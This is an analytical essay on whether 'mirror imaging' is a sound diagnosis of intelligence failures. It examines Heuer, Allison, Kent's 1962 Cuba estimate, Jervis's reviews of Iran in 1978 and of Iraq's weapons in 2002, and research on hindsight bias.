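# Critiques of mirror imaging as a diagnosis of intelligence failure

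## What is mirror imaging, and how does it differ from assuming a rational adversary?

In intelligence analysis, mirror imaging is the error of assuming that another actor, usually a foreign government or its leader, shares one's own values, beliefs or way of reasoning. Analysts judge what other states possess and what they will do next, often from evidence that would fit several answers. When the evidence runs out, it is easiest for them to rely on their own sense of what a sensible government would do. The CIA trains new analysts to resist mirror imaging, and the term appears regularly in postmortems, the inquiries that follow a wrong estimate.

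Critics of mirror imaging as a diagnosis complain that people tend to make it only after they know the outcome, and that the opposite habit, treating an adversary as alien or irrational, produces mistakes of its own. The most important cases for both complaints are Iran in 1977–78 and Iraq's weapons in 2002–03, which the political scientist Robert Jervis examined in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Weighing either complaint requires separating mirror imaging from the rational-actor assumption, since writers on intelligence often conflate the two. The rational-actor assumption is that an actor chooses the means that best serve its goals, given what it believes.

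### Heuer's account

Richards Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for readers inside the CIA, describes mirror imaging as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know how the other side thinks assumes it will act as the United States would in the same circumstances. A sentence beginning "if I were running the Indian Government" is a sign of mirror imaging. The example is pertinent because American agencies had failed to foresee India's nuclear tests in 1998, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

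Heuer's other example dates from 1977, when the agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed the evidence because they thought Pretoria had no enemy on whom it could effectively use a nuclear weapon. Heuer accepts that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have to reason this way, but says the analyst should then put little confidence in the result.

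In a less familiar passage from an earlier chapter of the same book, Heuer warns that analysts too often conclude that a foreign government is behaving irrationally or against its own best interest. He thinks this conclusion frequently shows that they have projected American values and concepts onto that government. An analyst who calls a leader irrational may therefore still be mirror imaging, because the analyst may have judged the leader's conduct against American aims.

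### Goals, beliefs and reasoning

Heuer defines mirror imaging as inferring that others will do something because we would do it. But an act depends on the actor's goals, its beliefs about the situation, and how it reasons from these to a choice, and an analyst can project any of the three separately. The textbook formula for rational choice distinguishes them. A rational actor picks the act *a* with the highest value of Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*), where *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, *p* is the probability the actor gives to each state, and *u* measures how much the actor likes each result. Its goals determine *u*, its beliefs determine *p*, and its reasoning is the rule of picking the highest total. The rational-actor assumption supplies only that rule. The analyst still has to estimate *u* and *p*, and one bad way to do so is mirror imaging, which substitutes the analyst's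 own goals and beliefs for the actor's.

South Africa illustrates the difference between mirror imaging and assuming a rational adversary. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs. Officials later described a strategy that relied little on dropping them on a neighbour. They wanted the white minority government to survive, and they believed that if it came under serious attack, revealing the bomb would push Western powers to intervene. Few people in Washington shared that goal or that belief, but for a government that held both, building a test site in the desert was a rational step. An analyst who assumed that Pretoria was rationally pursuing its own aims would have had no reason to dismiss the evidence.

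The two are easy to confuse in practice. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), an article in the CIA's journal, reproduces a list of common analytic errors that the agency's training school drew up in 2005. One entry, "engaging in mirror imaging and using a rational actor model", lists the two together as if they were a single error.

### Allison's models and the argument after them

Anyone who speaks of what "Pretoria" or "Moscow" wants assumes that a government has one mind. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, attacked that assumption in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 three times, each with a different model.

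Model I treats a government as a single rational actor. An analyst using it to explain the Soviet missiles in Cuba looks for a purpose that would make the deployment sensible, such as protecting Cuba from invasion or narrowing the American lead in long-range missiles. Model II treats a government as a loose collection of large organisations, each following its own routines, so that much of what looks like a decision is the result of standard procedure. In Model III, officials with different jobs and stakes bargain, and the outcome may be one that none of them would have chosen alone.

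Soviet crews moved the missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, then built the launch sites without camouflage, in much the same layout that American photo interpreters knew from the Soviet Union. This is hard to explain under Model I, as the choice of a single mind bent on concealment, but it makes sense if construction troops were doing what they always did. Model III adds questions that Model I leaves out, such as who in Moscow wanted the missiles and whose objections went unheard. An analyst who read a leader's goals, beliefs and reasoning correctly could therefore still get the country's behaviour wrong, because no single reasoner produced it, and that error would not be mirror imaging.

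Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in "Rethinking Allison's Models" (1992) that Allison had criticised a weak version of the rational actor model. His Model I actor has settled goals and takes little account of an adversary who is also choosing. Theories of rational choice had long allowed for multiple goals, uncertainty, decisions over many periods, and above all strategic interaction, in which the best move depends on how the other side will respond. A government that is rational in this fuller sense may bluff, hide things or gamble. Bendor and Hammond were equally critical of the other two models. Simple routines can combine into complicated behaviour, so Model II does not imply that behaviour is as predictable as Allison concluded, and Model III has so many components that it is hard to say what it rules out.

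Their point about Model I seems right, but it makes forecasting harder. When an actor's choice depends on what it expects its opponent to do, the analyst must estimate the actor's beliefs about the opponent, and an analyst with enough freedom in choosing those beliefs can make almost any act look rational. The assumption of rationality is then easier to defend, but by itself it rules out fewer acts.

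John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato take a different view in *How States Think* (2023), arguing that most states are rational most of the time. They consider a leader rational if he or she works from a credible theory of international politics, and a state rational if its policymakers also pool their views in vigorous, uninhibited debate. Neither standard requires anyone to maximise utility. They studied ten decisions that other scholars commonly cite as irrational, five of grand strategy and five in crises, and judged all ten rational, including Germany's conduct in July 1914 and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. They judged four other decisions non-rational, including the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003, which they say relied on discredited theories about spreading democracy by force and followed a debate that senior officials had shut down.

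In *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange with Mearsheimer and Rosato, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo objected that debate does not remove bias and may entrench it. She could cite *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022), which found in three large group experiments that groups were just as prone as individuals to several biases that favour hawkish choices. Mearsheimer and Rosato discount such experiments because people answering a survey for a small reward have little at stake. That is a fair caution about the size of the effects, but the two still have not explained how discussion would cancel out leaders' errors.

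Her other, stronger objection is that an outside observer can seldom tell real deliberation from a performance of it. Days before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin convened his Security Council on television and every member agreed with him, yet Mearsheimer and Rosato class the decision to invade as rational. They answer that no minister or top general lost his post in the run-up to the war, which hardly shows that anyone argued. It is also unclear what makes a theory credible. A reviewer in The American Conservative finished the book unsure whether there was any standard beyond the two men's own opinion. Joshua Kertzer, in *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024), adds that they mistake psychologists' revisions of particular modelling assumptions for a rejection of rationality, and that they claim more than their evidence supports. He is surely right about their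 claim regarding how often states act rationally, because ten hard cases can show that decisions with a bad reputation had reasons behind them, but not what most states do most of the time.

The definition is also hard for intelligence analysts to apply, because it depends on a process inside a foreign government that they rarely see. The theories it counts as credible are realist and liberal ones, which Western scholars of international relations use, so an analyst who tested foreign leaders against them would risk the projection that Heuer warned about. The thinner assumption, that an actor does what serves its goals as it sees the situation, is safer to apply to foreign leaders.

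### The September 1962 estimate

How well the assumption of a rational adversary works depends on what else analysts assume about that adversary. The best-documented example comes from the Cuban missile crisis, which Allison studied. In the summer of 1962, Soviet arms shipments to Cuba rose steeply. On 19 September the American agencies issued *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), a Special National Intelligence Estimate, which is a formal joint judgment on a single pressing question. They concluded that Moscow's main purpose was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They considered medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which they granted would give the Soviet Union considerable military advantage. But they thought a submarine base was more likely, and that either would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date. An agency telegram of 18 September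 gives the risk of American intervention as the reason for doubting that Moscow would take such a step. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA board responsible for such estimates, defended this one two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), writing that the estimators had almost no evidence. The agency's inspector general later picked out eight reports that could relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought that at most two or three of them should have made anyone stop and reconsider, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. The estimators therefore judged what was plausible from the caution Soviet leaders had shown in earlier crises and from American anger over Castro. They assumed that Moscow must be aware of that anger and concluded that it would not run the risk. "We missed the Soviet decision", Kent wrote,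 because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He even claimed a kind of vindication, arguing that events had shown that his colleagues read the American mood correctly and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had not.

This is a strange defence, because the board's job was to predict what the Soviet government would do, not the American mood. Soviet actions depended on Khrushchev's picture of the United States, whether or not it was accurate. Kent lists four conditions under which a foreign leader's conduct is fairly easy to forecast: he is in his right mind, he cannot decide entirely alone, he knows his country's traditional interests, and he is well informed. The board wrongly assumed the last condition held. Smith, who re-examined Kent's article more than four decades later, found no sign that anyone had tested the assumption that Moscow understood how Americans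 felt about Castro. He writes that the estimators' model of a Soviet decision-maker was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor".

Smith, drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, also reports that Khrushchev seems to have feared an American invasion of Cuba and calculated that missiles already operational when Washington discovered them would prevent the United States from acting. Kent had guessed that Soviet leaders saw American resolve weakening after the Bay of Pigs and the Berlin Wall, but on Smith's reading Khrushchev thought the United States was aggressive.

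A leader who fears the consequences of doing nothing can rationally take a gamble with less confidence of success than a leader who does not. Let *G* be the gain to Moscow if the missiles become operational and stay, *L* the loss if Washington forces them out, and *p* the chance of success as Khrushchev saw it. If doing nothing carries no loss, deployment is the better choice when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is three times *G*. Khrushchev then needs *p* above 0.75. If doing nothing also carries an expected loss as large as *G*, because Cuba may fall to an invasion, the threshold drops to 0.5.

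Smith misplaces the fault by calling Kent's remark about Khrushchev an instance of the fallacy of the rational-actor model. The estimate was right about the main Soviet goal, the defence of Cuba, but Kent concedes that he and his colleagues did not ask whether Moscow might think long-range missiles would serve it. A rational actor with that goal and Khrushchev's beliefs could well have sent the missiles. The estimators were wrong about one Soviet belief, because they assumed that the Soviet leadership shared their own view of what the United States would do.

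Even that charge is somewhat too broad. Much of the estimate rested on the Soviet record of caution, which is evidence about the Soviet Union rather than a projection of American thinking. Critics who told Kent to see the world through Soviet eyes irritated him, and he compared them to people who visit pastry cooks to recommend wheat flour. He had also watched another service set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists and produced flawless Marxist solutions no Soviet leader would have considered. His own best suggestion, which he reached after the crisis, was narrower. He pointed out that studying an American ambassador doesn't show what a Soviet one does, and suggested that perhaps Moscow trusted stolen documents over its embassy's account of American opinion. That is a hypothesis about the source of a particular false belief, of the kind an analyst using Allison's Model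 II would consider.

Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba may not have been a mistake. He had to withdraw them, but he got an American promise not to invade Cuba and a private promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

John McCone, the director of central intelligence, did expect the missiles, and told a group of senior officials so on 10 August. According to Jervis, McCone had the same evidence as his analysts and read it no more carefully, but he believed that the details of the nuclear balance shape world politics, so he expected Khrushchev to want to improve his position. This is hard to describe as anything but attributing his own belief to the adversary. If Smith and Gaddis are right that the nuclear balance was a secondary motive, McCone reached the right answer by mirror imaging, and partly for the wrong reason.

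### Ruthless but not foolish

Jervis opens his book with Kent's sentence about Khrushchev and builds a general claim on it. He argues that states expect their adversaries to be crafty and ruthless, but not foolish. Each side's error contributes to the other's. When an adversary misjudges how others will respond, it does something that looks senseless from outside, and the other side fails to see the move coming because it knows how it would respond.

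Pearl Harbor is his clearest case. Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the United States would be willing to fight a limited war and lose it. American officials saw the confrontation as part of a life-and-death struggle against fascism, and found the idea that they would settle for Japanese domination of the Pacific both foreign and insulting. Similarly, before the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, foreseeing that Saddam Hussein might annex the whole country would have meant accepting that he expected Washington to put up with it. In 1982 British officials thought Argentina would try lesser forms of pressure before seizing the Falkland Islands. It never occurred to them that Argentina saw those steps as the risky ones because they might lead Britain to ally itself with Chile. The British found General Pinochet's regime too repugnant to consider such an alliance.

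In each of these cases the adversary's aims were fairly clear, but analysts did not understand how the adversary saw their own country. The better an official knows what Washington or London would do, the harder it is to take seriously the possibility that a foreign leader has it wrong. Jervis adds that such pictures are often partly wishful. A government under pressure comes to believe what it needs to believe in order to act, and an outsider who does not feel the pressure cannot easily reproduce the belief. This is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer and Rosato, who found no sign of emotion or mental shortcuts in Tokyo in 1941. The thin rational-actor assumption is compatible with either account, since it concerns only how a government acts on its beliefs, not how it formed them. Even if an analyst manages to reconstruct such a belief, colleagues may dismiss the result as far-fetched and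 demeaning to both countries.

Nobody knows how common the pattern is. Jervis points out that when two governments read each other correctly, they usually adjust in time to avoid a damaging clash, and such cases seem too unremarkable to study.

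## Can mirror imaging be identified before the outcome is known?

Governments seldom order a postmortem on an estimate that proved right, so nearly every known case of mirror imaging comes from an estimate that proved wrong. John McCone is an exception. He apparently reached the right answer about Cuba by mirror imaging, and people remember him for his foresight. Nobody knows how many other correct estimates rest on the same kind of reasoning, because hardly anyone has looked.

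That gap is the basis of the hindsight criticism. To show that mirror imaging leads to failure, a critic has to compare how often estimates fail with it and without it, and a reviewer who studies only failures cannot do that. Suppose that 20 out of 100 estimates prove wrong, and that mirror imaging appears in 15 of those 20 and in 60 of the 80 correct ones. The failure rate is then one in five both with mirror imaging (15 of 75) and without it (5 of 25), but a reviewer who saw only the wrong estimates would find mirror imaging in most of them and might blame it for the failures.

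Social scientists call this mistake searching on the dependent variable, and Jervis admits that his own book, which covers two failures, is open to the charge. He still thinks failures are worth studying, because a reviewer can often compare people or agencies within a single case. But he urged the CIA to also examine its successes and its false alarms, when analysts expected a government to fall and it survived. An agency that reviews only the dangers it missed may conclude that its analysts are too complacent, when they may be just as prone to false alarms.

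### Wrong estimates and unreasonable ones

Later events can show that an estimate was wrong, but to show that it was unreasonable, a reviewer has to check how well the analysts used the evidence they had. Jervis complains that reviewers often take a wrong answer as proof that the thinking behind it was flawed. He thinks better analysis of Iran and of Iraq's weapons would mostly have made the agencies less certain, without changing their conclusions.

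Jervis (2017) returned to the point in *The mother of all post-mortems*, which reviewed the findings of the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation of the 2003 war. The inquiry's members had insisted several times that they were not relying on hindsight. Jervis replied that the whole inquiry depended on hindsight, because a widespread belief that the war had been an unnecessary failure had prompted it. If Saddam Hussein had turned out to have active weapons programmes, few people would have noticed that the intelligence agencies had been too certain, had not examined their assumptions and had trusted their sources too much.

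His remark suggests testing any postmortem by asking whether it would contain the same criticisms if the estimate had proved right. If it would not, the criticisms rest largely on the outcome. The analysts may still be at fault, however. Jervis adds that the poor preparation for occupying Iraq would have been a failure even if the occupation had gone smoothly and nobody had complained about it.

### Iran, 1977–78

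During 1978, protests against the Shah of Iran grew from demonstrations in the religious city of Qom into a national movement, and strikes reached the oil industry. As late as August, the CIA's analysts issued a paper saying that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation, and they did not recognise that the Shah's rule was in serious danger until about the start of November. Robert Bowie, who ran the analytic side of the agency, asked Jervis and a CIA analyst close to retirement to find out what had gone wrong. Jervis wrote most of their report in the spring of 1979, and it is the longest part of *Why Intelligence Fails*.

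Much of the analysts' confidence rested on a belief that the Shah would crush the unrest if it became dangerous. Since he had not done so, they inferred that it was not dangerous. Jervis's main complaint is that almost nothing could have corrected this belief in time. The Shah would have held back whether he felt secure or was unwilling to use massive force, and only a near-collapse would have shown which was true. The belief was still sensible, because the Shah had put down protests by force in 1963, his army was loyal until very late in 1978, and most dictators in his position would have used it. Diplomats, journalists and even some of his political enemies agreed that he could crush the unrest.

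The analysts were not projecting American values when they made this error. Throughout the crisis, Washington urged the Shah to avoid repression and continue his reforms, and State Department officials seem to have thought a crackdown unnecessary and unlikely to work. The analysts expected him to ignore their own government's advice and crack down, because of his record and how autocrats usually behave. If he had used the army's full strength that September and survived, the same belief would have seemed shrewd.

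Why the Shah held back is still uncertain. He had cancer and kept it secret. As far as Jervis can tell, the Shah's French doctors did not tell even their own government, and the CIA had described him as in good health in November 1977. Jervis suspects that the illness changed the Shah's calculations because he wanted to hand real power to his son, who had less experience and a weaker hold on the army. Massive repression would have strengthened the generals and left the son dependent on them, so it made sense to gamble on limited force and further reform. If that is right, the Shah acted rationally, and the analysts mistook his goal by assuming that he wanted above all to save his own rule. Calling that mirror imaging would stretch the term to cover any assumption about what rulers want.

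Jervis also thinks that the Shah was more hesitant than he looked, as CIA assessments from the decade after the 1953 coup had recognised, and that he suspected Britain and the United States of stirring up the protests. Their assurances of support may have alarmed him.

The neglect of religion fits the diagnosis better. Jervis wrote that people in a secular culture find it hard to understand religious belief from the inside, and that in the late 1970s it seemed inconceivable that anything so backward could decide the fate of a modernising country. But the diagnosis is hard to apply to the CIA's lead political analyst on Iran, who knew the language and culture extremely well, took a strong interest in the clergy and completed a long paper on the religious leadership that summer. In their 1979 report, Jervis and his colleague concluded that the analysts' experience had reduced the danger of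 ethnocentrism, the habit of judging other societies by the standards of one's own. Iranians could also make the same mistake. Many of those whom American officials met came from a Westernised elite with similar views about religion, and Jervis thinks the secular opposition understood events no better than the CIA did.

Nationalism provides a clearer example. Everyone in Washington knew that the Shah was not an American puppet. Officials assumed that Iranians believed the same, so they did not see that many Iranians hated him because they thought he was one. Analysts watched for violent protests against the United States, like those Ayatollah Khomeini had led in 1964, and were reassured when none occurred.

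The forecast that the opposition would split is harder to classify. Analysts expected moderate clergy to accept reforms from the Shah and break with Khomeini, who was in exile and wanted the monarchy gone. Jervis and his colleague called the idea that a compromise made obvious sense "a typically American view". But they pointed out that the analysts could have reached the same forecast from a different premise, that Iranians submit to superior power rather than bargain, so the moderates would settle out of fear of the army. Religious leaders had also split fairly often in modern Iranian history. The two men had the analysts' papers and could interview the analysts, yet they disagreed about how much ethnocentrism had affected the work.

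Bowie sent their report to David Blee, formerly the senior intelligence officer for the region, and to a review panel of three experienced outsiders. By Jervis's account, all four thought that American policy had influenced the estimates more than he allowed. One of them, the former ambassador William Leonhart, also objected that Jervis had criticised the agency's managers without documenting what they did or failed to do, and Jervis concedes this. On policy, he answers that if commitment to the Shah had kept the CIA from seeing the danger, journalists and less committed governments should have seen it sooner, but they did not. His answer also counts against American mirror imaging as the main cause, because non-Americans made the same mistakes.

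Jervis also heard that a CIA official had said an expert on misperception was bound to find it. He admits that the remark was not completely wrong.

### Experiments on hindsight and on naming biases

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, described three experiments on what psychologists now call hindsight bias, the tendency to think that a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn the result, while four others each read a different ending, presented as true. All of them then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who had read that Britain won gave it 57%.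 In all 24 such comparisons, students who had read that an ending was true rated it more likely than those who did not know the result, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, and at 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

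In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending, and the average effect of knowing it was still 9.2 points. In the third, which comes closest to a postmortem, he asked 94 students to guess what other students, who did not know the ending, had estimated. Students who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than students who knew none. Fischhoff compared this to a failure of empathy and suggested that the students were projecting their own judgments onto other people. A reviewer who cannot set aside the fall of the Shah likewise projects their own judgment onto the analysts of 1978, which is in effect mirror imaging.

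Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, found the bias among 890 people, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil under a plan registered in advance. They found no difference in their main analysis, and only a small one, of 0.12, when they pooled all the comparisons. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but researchers have found it in many other settings, as Fischhoff recounts in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect. If he is right, the Iraq Inquiry's assurances that it had avoided hindsight are weak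 evidence that it did.

Outcomes also affect how many errors of reasoning reviewers find, at least in medicine. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) gave 37 doctors eight case histories and a list of cognitive biases, and asked which biases were present in each case. The doctors belonged to a society for improving diagnosis, so they presumably knew the subject. They named 1.75 biases on average in the half of the cases where the outcome implied a correct diagnosis, and 3.45 where it implied a wrong one. They also barely agreed on which biases were present. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, no bias scored above 0.044.

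It can be reasonable to name more biases after a bad outcome, since a wrong diagnosis is some evidence of faulty reasoning. The lack of agreement is a more serious problem, because finding a bias in a failed case explains very little if experts cannot agree on whether it is present. However, the study was small, and Sherbino, who co-wrote it, adds in an online summary, *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, that the cases may have lacked detail and that the literature does not define the biases clearly.

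A newer and larger study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024), asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care itself in four cases whose endings were varied. In a case of abdominal pain, 88% judged the care adequate when the patient did well, 84% when they were not told the outcome, and 44% when the patient did badly. The ending made no difference in a headache case that the researchers had chosen as an example of excellent care. Hindsight may distort judgments most when the work was already open to criticism, as intelligence estimates usually are.

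Neither group of doctors was judging intelligence work or looking for mirror imaging, but a comparable experiment with analysts would be easy to run. Researchers could give experienced analysts the same estimate about a disguised country, tell half of them that it had proved right, and compare how often each half found mirror imaging in it.

### Testing the diagnosis in advance

A diagnosis of mirror imaging can be correct even if it is made after the outcome is known. The analysts who misjudged Moscow in September 1962 put their reasoning in writing before anyone photographed a missile site, so their mistaken assumption predated the discovery of the missiles.

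To establish such a diagnosis, a reviewer needs evidence, recorded at the time, that the analysts held the assumption and that they drew it from their own outlook rather than from what they knew about the other side. This evidence is often scarce. In the CIA's papers on Iran, Jervis mostly found assertions without the reasoning behind them. When he interviewed the analysts a few months later, they remembered well what they had thought but were often badly wrong about when they had thought it.

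He recommended that analysts make explicit predictions, mainly to notice when events no longer fitted their beliefs rather than to keep score. In 1978 analysts had implicitly compared each demonstration with those of the previous weeks, so as unrest grew, they came to think a secure Shah could tolerate more of it. To identify mirror imaging, analysts would also need to write down what should happen if the other side thinks as they do, what should happen on a rival view, and which evidence would distinguish the two.

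The forecast that the opposition would split shows how this might have worked. In late August 1978 a new prime minister, Jafar Sharif-Emami, made large concessions to the clergy, and on 8 September the government imposed martial law in Tehran and other cities. Three views about the moderate clergy imply different responses to these events.

| View of the moderates | After the concessions | After martial law |
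|---|---|---|
| They weigh an offer as American politicians would | Negotiate | Negotiate, to prevent worse |
| They yield only to superior power | Demand more | Settle |
| They cannot afford to break with Khomeini | Demand more | Refuse |
| *What the CIA's sources reported* | *New demands* | *No interest in a compromise by mid-September* |

By mid-September the third view fitted best, about seven weeks before the CIA concluded that the Shah might not survive. Analysts could have thought of this view at the time, because the American embassy had reported on 17 August that no ayatollah wanted to lose his followers by appearing soft. But such a table is easy to draw up once one knows about the revolution, and later reports were less clear-cut. In October embassy officials wrote that the moderates were lowering their demands and negotiating with the government. Jervis says that even in retrospect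 he cannot tell how close the opposition came to splitting.

A failed prediction would also not show that the analyst had reached it by mirror imaging. Showing that would require analysts to record their reasons along with their predictions, and reviewers who did not know the outcomes to read a mix of right and wrong estimates. Those reviewers might still disagree about which estimates contained mirror imaging, as Zwaan and colleagues found when doctors tried to identify biases. If so, counting failures would not resolve the question until analysts had agreed on what qualifies as mirror imaging.

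## Did analysts misjudge Iraq's weapons because they assumed Saddam thought like them?

Reviewers still disagree about whether the American estimate of Iraq's weapons contains mirror imaging, though few estimates since Pearl Harbor have had as many postmortems. *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) issued in October 2002, covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, together called weapons of mass destruction (WMD). The intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They did not think Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapon yet, but wrote that he "remains intent on acquiring them".

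Some agencies dissented on particular points. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw too little evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, and the Department of Energy doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were for enriching uranium. Nobody suggested that Saddam might have ended his programmes altogether.

After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a CIA-sponsored team, searched for the weapons and concluded that Iraq had had no militarily significant stocks since about the mid-1990s. The CIA then reviewed its own work. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's summary (2006), the agency now believed that Iraq had taken no steps to produce nuclear weapons since 1991 and had wanted the tubes for artillery rockets. The WMD Commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, thought the agencies had got almost nothing right except that Iraq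 had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

### What a disarmed Iraq would have done

Much of the agencies' confidence came from how Iraq had treated UN inspectors since 1991. Iraqi officials admitted to activities only when inspectors confronted them with direct evidence, and they moved materials and records out the back door as inspectors arrived at the front. In Defense Media Network's *Prevailing Beliefs*, James Wirtz, an intelligence scholar who studied under Jervis and worked with him on a postmortem of the NIE, attributes the error to a "rationality bias". He says analysts saw that Saddam was doing himself serious political harm by impeding the search, and believed no rational leader would do that with nothing to hide.

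The CIA came closer to a diagnosis of mirror imaging in *Misreading Intentions* (2006), its classified review of how it had interpreted Iraq's conduct. In extracts published in the National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), the agency admits that analysts concentrated on "what was most important to us", the hunt for WMD, and thought less about what a paranoid dictatorship would want to protect. It adds that, viewed through "an Iraqi prism", the regime needed to preserve its reputation, security, technological capabilities and status.

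To infer from Saddam's obstruction that he had weapons, an analyst had to assume that he was rational and make two further assumptions about his beliefs and goals: that he understood the consequences of obstruction, and that he had nothing except weapons worth protecting despite them. Analysts also hardly saw the real Saddam as someone like themselves, since they thought of him as a practised liar who had gassed his enemies. If they projected their own thinking onto anyone, it was onto an imaginary Saddam who had disarmed. They expected him to open his sites and produce his records, as an innocent party would in their own country.

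Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much depended on that expectation. Let *W* mean that Iraq has weapons and *O* that it obstructs inspectors. Then

P(*W* | *O*) = P(*O* | *W*) P(*W*) / [P(*O* | *W*) P(*W*) + P(*O* | not *W*) P(not *W*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that Iraq's record leads an analyst to put P(*W*) at 0.8, and that an armed Iraq would obstruct with probability 0.9. If the analyst thinks a disarmed Iraq would obstruct with probability 0.1, seeing obstruction raises P(*W*) to 97%. If the correct probability is 0.7, P(*W*) should rise only to 84%. Mirror imaging inflates the analyst's certainty here, but the record had already made it likely that Iraq had weapons. For an analyst who began at 50%, the two figures would be 90% and 56%, so the error matters more when the record is weaker evidence of weapons.

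The expectation had some basis in how other governments had behaved. In January 2003 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, cited South Africa, Ukraine and Kazakhstan as countries that had given up nuclear weapons and helped outsiders to verify it. These cases were a poor guide to Iraq, but an analyst who relied on them was generalising from other governments rather than from American thinking, which is a different mistake from mirror imaging.

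Similar reasoning about what Saddam would think sensible also produced correct answers. The State Department's intelligence bureau dismissed reports that Iraq was seriously trying to buy uranium from Niger, because it thought Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was "bound to be caught". CIA analysts doubted that Saddam was working closely with al-Qaeda because they did not think it fit his interests. Jervis praises the bureau for its answer, but he doesn't think its analysts read the evidence more carefully than anyone else.

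### Jervis on empathy and plausibility

In *The Iraq WMD Intelligence Failure*, a chapter of his 2010 book, Jervis disputes the common view that the agencies failed because they lacked empathy, meaning the ability to work out how a situation looks to another actor. He grants that few American analysts spoke Arabic or had lived in Iraq, but he argues that they did try to see the world from Saddam's point of view and correctly concluded that he had strong reasons to want WMD. He says their mistake was to think that Saddam saw the United States as his main enemy.

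That last point needs qualification. The NIE attributed Iraq's interest in WMD mainly to its ambition to dominate the region and its hostile relations with neighbours, especially Iran and Israel, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the postwar evidence supported this. Saddam told an interrogator that he had not considered the United States an enemy. Yet the Iraq Survey Group found that during the 1990s he and his party regarded an American invasion as the greatest potential threat to the regime, though he thought it very unlikely. By late 2002 he had persuaded himself that Washington would not attack because it already had the military presence it wanted in the region. Analysts who thought he must see the war coming had made much the same mistake as the estimators of September 1962, who assumed that Moscow understood the American mood.

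Jervis also argues that intelligence services in the region, and in countries that opposed the war, believed Iraq had active programmes. If Arab services made the same error, American assumptions can hardly be the main cause. This is a good argument against a peculiarly American bias, but the services did not reach their conclusions fully independently. Many relied on what UN inspectors had reported before leaving in 1998. The most important source on biological weapons was an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, whose stories reached the Americans through German intelligence and proved false.

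The agreement was also less complete than Jervis believed. In a study reported by paNOW, a Canadian news site, Alan Barnes of Carleton University found that Canada's assessments of Iraq in 2002 and 2003 were largely correct. In Australia, a parliamentary committee found that the Defence Intelligence Organisation had been sceptical throughout, according to a column republished by Sam Adams Associates for Integrity in Intelligence, a group that honours whistleblowers.

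Jervis attributes the misjudgment mainly to plausibility, meaning how well a claim fits what people already believe about an actor, apart from any new report. Saddam had built WMD before and had used chemical weapons effectively against Iran. He had money, skilled technicians and a network for buying equipment abroad, and no obvious reason to hinder inspectors other than hiding weapons. Jervis points out that analysts would rightly have read the intercepted Iraqi orders to remove traces of chemical weapons differently if the same orders had come from Canada.

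The true account, by contrast, would have sounded too absurd in 2002 to persuade anyone. Iraqi scientists could not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. Officials did not want to declare any records of chemical attacks on Iran in case someone used them to sue Iraq. The aluminium tubes had suspiciously precise specifications partly because engineers were compensating for faults in the rocket programme that they could not fix without quarrelling with the crony of Saddam's who ran it. Jervis knows of no outside observer, in the Arab world or among opponents of the war, who came close to this explanation.

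However, he concedes much to the critics. Analysts assumed that foreign actors were "rational as Americans understand rationality", and found it hard to empathise with confusion, improvisation and corruption. They never noted that Saddam's behaviour in the eighteen months before the war was close to suicidal, which was puzzling whether or not he had weapons.

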